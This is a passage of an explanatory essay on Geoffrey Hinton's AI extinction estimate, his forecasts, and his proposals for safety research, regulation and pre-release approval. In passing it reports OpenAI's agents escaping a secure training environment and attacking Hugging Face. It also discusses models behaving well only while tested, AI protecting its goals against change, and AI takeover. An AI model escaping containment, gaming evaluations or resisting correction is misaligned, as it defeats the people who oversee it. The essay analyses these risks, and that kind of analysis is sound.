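Hinton puts the probability somewhere between the two because he does not know which of them is right. That is a reason to avoid both extremes, but it does not support 10 or 20% over 3 or 60%.

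### Huang's objection and the bus

Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chip company Nvidia, criticized the estimate on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. Klein had presented it as a 10 to 20% chance of societal collapse, which is different from extinction. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang called the figure "not grounded on science" and said it wasn't scientific just because it came from a scientist. He also called such predictions hurtful because they could frighten young people out of going to college.

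Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on, but he is right that no research produced this number. A month earlier, Hinton himself had told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess". They disagree about whether a guess should change what people do. Hinton told *The Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk and was not predicting anything specific. He said that someone who heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it.

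Forecasters can test their probabilities when events repeat. If it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain, those forecasts are good. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it, so no such test can show whether 10% is a better estimate than 2% or 40%. Hinton's estimate still shows that somebody who knows the technology well considers the danger neither negligible nor certain, which is enough for some decisions. With more than eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction, a tenth of Hinton's lower figure, means over 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of safety research.

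The bus comparison goes further than Hinton's own position, though. A passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, but Hinton thinks that AI will be magnificent for healthcare and education, and that nobody will stop developing it. Deciding whether to accept a 10% risk for large benefits is more like deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, where the size of the risk matters a great deal and a gut feeling is a poor way to estimate it.

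### How Hinton's forecasts have fared

Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Three of them can be compared with what has happened since.

At a Toronto conference in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening and pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%. Interim results had shown that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading work. Hinton was therefore right that AI would become very good at reading scans, though the trial tested AI working with radiologists and not alone. But his advice was bad. Steve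 Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Radiologists also talk to doctors and patients and carry out procedures, and cheaper scan reading can lead hospitals to order more scans. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His forecast about reasoning has been much more accurate. On *60 Minutes* in October 2023 he said that in five years AI might well reason better than people. With almost two years to go, it already does in parts of mathematics and programming. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's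 most famous problem*). He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The same month METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Progress is harder to judge on work without checkable answers, so the forecast has not yet come true for reasoning in general, but Huang was plainly wrong to say "all".

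Hinton's third forecast is about jobs. He told Bartlett that for mundane intellectual labour AI was "just going to replace everybody", and he advised people to consider becoming plumbers. His example was his niece, who answers complaints to a health service. A chatbot has cut the time she spends on each letter from 25 minutes to five, so he reasoned that the service would need a fifth as many people like her. This assumes that the number of letters stays the same, and he made an exception for healthcare, where people always want more. In December 2025 he predicted that in 2026 AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). He was still forecasting mass unemployment in August 2026 (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*).

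Mass unemployment has not arrived. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Call centres, which Hinton singled out, have begun to shrink. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, far less than the four-fifths cut that his niece's example implies. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (Hinton, 2026), an interviewer gave Hinton one possible reason for the smaller drop, which is that staff can spend longer on the remaining calls when AI takes the simple enquiries.

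The unemployment rate may miss some of the effect. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reported that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The two organizations traced the gap to hires that companies never made, and named AI only as a possible cause. Hinton gave no date for mass unemployment, so these figures cannot refute him, but they show that employers have so far replaced people much more slowly than the technology has improved.

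## Hinton's calls for safety research and regulation

When Hinton left Google, he had no remedy to propose. "I'm not sure there is a solution," he told the *MIT Technology Review* conference in May 2023 (Courthouse News, *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*). Around the same time, he said that the answer to climate change was to stop burning carbon, but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Fortune, 2023). By autumn 2026 he wanted governments to make companies prove that powerful AI systems are safe before releasing them.

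### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 AI researchers and others signed it, according to KUNC (2023). Hinton did not sign it, and told CNN's Jake Tapper that if people in America stopped, people in China would carry on.

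On 30 May Hinton signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It did not propose any particular response.

That autumn he told Rothman of The New Yorker that it was "not unreasonable" to wish AI would go away, but that AI was too useful for that to happen. On *60 Minutes* he said he could see no path that "guarantees safety". Pelley reported that Hinton wanted experiments to understand AI better, government regulation, and a world treaty banning military robots. Hinton did not say on the programme what the experiments should test or what the regulations should require.

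### Making AI that never wants to take over

By June 2025 Hinton had a clearer aim for the research. When Bartlett suggested ways a superintelligence might kill people, Hinton replied that nobody could stop something smarter than people from doing so if it wanted to. "What you have to do is prevent it ever wanting to," he said, in the transcript published by The Singju Post. On the podcast One Decision, he called a benevolent superintelligence "the only hope" because he saw no chance of stopping AI development.

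If Hinton is right, off switches and locked-down computers cannot be the final defence, because each depends on people outwitting the system. They can still be useful while people can outwit AI, and could give researchers more time to solve the harder problem.

Hinton explained the aim to Bartlett by comparing AI to a tiger cub. The cub is cuddly and interesting to watch, but its owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up, because by then it could do so in seconds. The comparison illustrates why motives matter more than restraint. Hinton also said that it is imperfect. People know that a grown tiger is dangerous because its instincts are inborn, but nobody knows whether training can produce an AI that does not want to take over.

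Hinton's one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, so the baby gets what it needs. Hinton credited this to hormones and to evolution, which he said "put a lot of work into that".

### The maternal instincts proposal

At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts", CNN Business reported, so that it would still care about people once it was much more powerful than they were. He rejected trying to keep AI submissive, arguing that a much smarter system would find ways around any such arrangement.

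Hinton has never claimed to know how to give AI maternal instincts. When a Canadian senator asked him in February 2026 how a government might legislate for them, he answered, "We don't even know if it is possible" (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

Developers cannot write a motive directly into a neural network. A system that cares about people and one that has merely learned that caring answers score well could give the same answers throughout training. To tell them apart, researchers would have to infer motives from the network's internal activity, or test it in situations it did not recognise as tests.

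The AI would also have to keep caring about people, but Hinton told Bartlett that an AI able to modify its own code could change anything about itself. In Las Vegas, he answered that a caring AI would not want to lose its maternal instinct, because it would not want people to die. This applies the subgoal argument to a good goal, since an agent has a reason to protect whatever goal it already has. But an AI would protect a slightly wrong goal just as firmly, so developers might get only one chance to set the goal correctly.

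Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, told CNN at the same conference that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's comparison to a mother and baby invites this objection because babies are not really in control. A mother responds to her baby's crying, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Hinton would have to reply that people cannot expect anything better, and he does think that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control. Under his proposal, people would survive and be cared for but would lose much of their power to govern themselves.

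LeCun responded that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's objective-driven AI, with empathy and submission to humans as two of the guardrails. They agree about empathy, but LeCun would build obedience into the system's design, while Hinton expects obedience to fail and wants the AI to have motives of its own that favour people.

Bartlett raised a simpler objection, that not all mothers care for their babies. Hinton agreed, saying that "bad things happen" when they do not. He also told Bartlett that machines were a long way from loving as people do, because the body matters so much in love. He could answer that a machine needs only the motive to care, not a body like ours. He thinks a small battle robot that runs away from a bigger one is really scared, even though it has no adrenaline. But this does not show that the motive would be reliable, which matters more in a superintelligence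 than in a mother because a superintelligence that did not care could endanger everyone, not just one mother's children.

### How much companies should spend on safety

In an April 2025 interview, covered in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, Hinton asked companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. CBS asked the leading AI companies what share they used for it, and none gave a number. A year earlier, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

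OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, for use over four years. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share. Hinton told Bartlett he was fairly sure that OpenAI had cut the fraction it first promised, and that he thought Sutskever had left over safety. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share would have shrunk as the company grew. Once its total computing power had tripled, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been less than 7% of the total.

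Hinton told the Canadian senators that perhaps 1% of AI researchers, or fewer, were working on how people could live with something more intelligent than themselves. This was a guess about researchers, not computing power, but it suggests how far he thinks the field is from devoting a third of its computing power to safety. He has not based the third on any estimate of what the research needs. A government that required it would also have to define safety research, because companies could otherwise count all their work on training chatbots to follow instructions, which makes the chatbots both safer and easier to sell.

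Hinton does not expect companies to spend so much voluntarily. In a remark quoted by Common Dreams, he said that "just leaving it to the profit motive of large companies" would not be enough. He told Bartlett that ordinary people could do little except press their governments to force companies to work on safety.

### Highly regulated capitalism

When Bartlett asked for a message to world leaders, Hinton said they needed "highly regulated capitalism". He wants rules under which companies can make large profits only by doing things that are good for people. In his view, Google Search did not need such rules because it simply made information available, but YouTube does because it earns more from advertising when it shows people increasingly extreme videos.

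Hinton overstated the law when he said that companies are legally obliged to maximise profits. American directors have wide discretion to weigh other interests, and OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law consider a stated public purpose. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that investors and competitors push companies towards profit.

Most of the risks Hinton wants governments to regulate come from people misusing AI, including, he says, all the short-term ones. In his interview with Bartlett, he listed cyberattacks, engineered viruses, corrupted elections, online echo chambers and lethal autonomous weapons. He worries about the weapons even if they work perfectly, because a powerful country would invade its neighbours more readily if it lost robots instead of soldiers.

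European rules do not cover those weapons, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Hinton complained to Bartlett that governments are willing to regulate companies and people but "not willing to regulate themselves". The EU justifies the exemption on the grounds that its treaties leave national security to the member states. Only something like the treaty Hinton wanted in 2023 could fill this gap.

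In 2024 Hinton supported California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Hinton told the Senate of Canada that the bill was "rather mild" and that the reasons for the veto were not quite clear. Newsom had said he vetoed it because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

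Hinton's advice to the Canadians was more concrete than anything he had told Bartlett. He said companies should have to test chatbots for every known problem and disclose the tests and the results. He also thought Canada and Europe could influence American companies by demanding this together, because the companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere.

### The Senate briefing and approval before release

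Senator Bernie Sanders invited Hinton to speak at a private, bipartisan one-hour briefing for American senators on 16 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack. No AI company was due to speak. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

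He told *The Atlantic* the following week that the senators had responded well to one argument, a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. According to 虎嗅网, he said on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October that developers of the most capable AI should likewise have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. The meeting had made him slightly more optimistic about politics, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

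A drug company must run trials and have the FDA review the evidence before it can sell a drug. Ma reports that Hinton also wants the government to have independent evaluators who test AI models themselves. This goes further than reviewing a company's own results. Hinton said regulation should act as a steering wheel and not as brakes, though an approval rule would still block any system that failed.

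Medicines are easier to test than AI. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, but there is no established test for whether a model would try to gain control, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only until it is over. Some checks would also come too late if they were done at release. OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure training environment, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have stopped them.

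A letter that Hinton signed on 13 October with Bengio and about 400 other scientists deals with that earlier stage. Constantin reports that the signatories want a global organisation to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. Such a record would matter because companies have reasons to keep their failures quiet. Hinton thus supports containment, even though he does not expect it to hold a superintelligence. He made the same distinction about a "kill switch" in September, telling CNN that it would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

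### Whether Hinton changed his mind about slowing down

Bartlett asked Hinton in June 2025 whether anything could slow AI down. "I don't believe we're going to slow it down," he said, because countries and companies were competing, and China would not slow down if the United States did. He did not say whether he would welcome a slowdown.

Four months later, in October 2025, he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This put Hinton on record as wanting at least this part of AI development to stop, however likely he thought that was.

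On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Two days later, Hinton told Australia's ABC radio that Amodei's warning was sensible. He said it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knew how to control them, according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. OpenAI and SpaceX also backed Amodei's call. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that a slowdown by the companies was better than nothing, but not enough.

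He returned to the subject in a Channel 4 News interview in November. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) places him in what Kennedy calls the "slow it down, fast" camp. In the remarks she quotes, he asks whether a worried researcher should join a relatively careful company such as Anthropic or "just try and slow everything down anyway". The ABC interview is clearer evidence of what he wants.

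Hinton's preference for a slowdown has therefore become more explicit, while his forecast has changed little, if at all. In October 2026 he was still saying that AI would not stop, which is consistent with wanting companies to delay the most dangerous systems. The politics changed most, because the heads of leading companies were now asking for a delay that he had thought competition would prevent.

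### Competition with China

The strongest case against slowing down rests on safety as well as national advantage. An AI that can do AI research would help its owner build a better one, so a small lead could grow quickly. If Chinese companies are less than a year behind, an American pause of a year or two would give them the lead. Nobody could easily check whether China had paused too, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is training. Superintelligence would then arrive at about the same time as it would have without the pause, perhaps from less careful developers. On this view, a careful company does more good by staying ahead, and a pause by one side could increase the danger.

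Hinton had used part of this argument himself when he explained why he had not signed the 2023 letter and when he spoke to Bartlett, but he now doubts that it justifies carrying on. When Bartlett pointed out that regulation could hurt the United States in competition with China, Hinton agreed, but asked whether a country should compete by doing a lot of harm to its own society. This is a good answer about extreme videos or unsafe chatbots, but it is less convincing about superintelligence, because a country that holds back would still suffer if another country's system took over.

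At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton argued that rival countries share an interest in preventing an AI takeover because no government wants to lose power to AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war. He also thinks the methods for making AI benevolent are largely separate from those for making it intelligent. If so, countries could share their safety research without giving up their lead in AI, and he proposed a network of national institutes to do this.

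This is a strong case for joint research, which needs little trust. A joint slowdown needs much more, because each side would have to know that the other was complying. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but expects its results to be very limited. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Senator Mark Warner makes the more modest case that the United States can have stronger safety measures without losing the race. That may well be true of testing and disclosure, which take far less time than a pause of a year or two.

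### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

Congress made little progress in the weeks after the briefing. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders had already been pressing companies to pause in August, so Hinton's testimony alone cannot explain the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), strong legislation became much more likely after the Democrats won both houses in November, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

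Some legislators have adopted weaker versions of what Hinton wants. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In 2025, California passed a successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law makes companies get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

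The US government came closer to that in practice. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to see top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as de facto licensing. Both actions came before Hinton briefed the senators.

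Companies' promises to stop have been less durable. In a letter to AI companies, Sanders quoted commitments by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to pause or halt development if the danger became greater than their safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

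The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). There is no evidence that Hinton's interviews led to the accord, and it falls short of what he asked for, because the companies will hire the auditors themselves and no law compels them to take part. The auditors are also due to start before the minimum standards on internal controls are ready, as the deadline for those is 31 January 2027.
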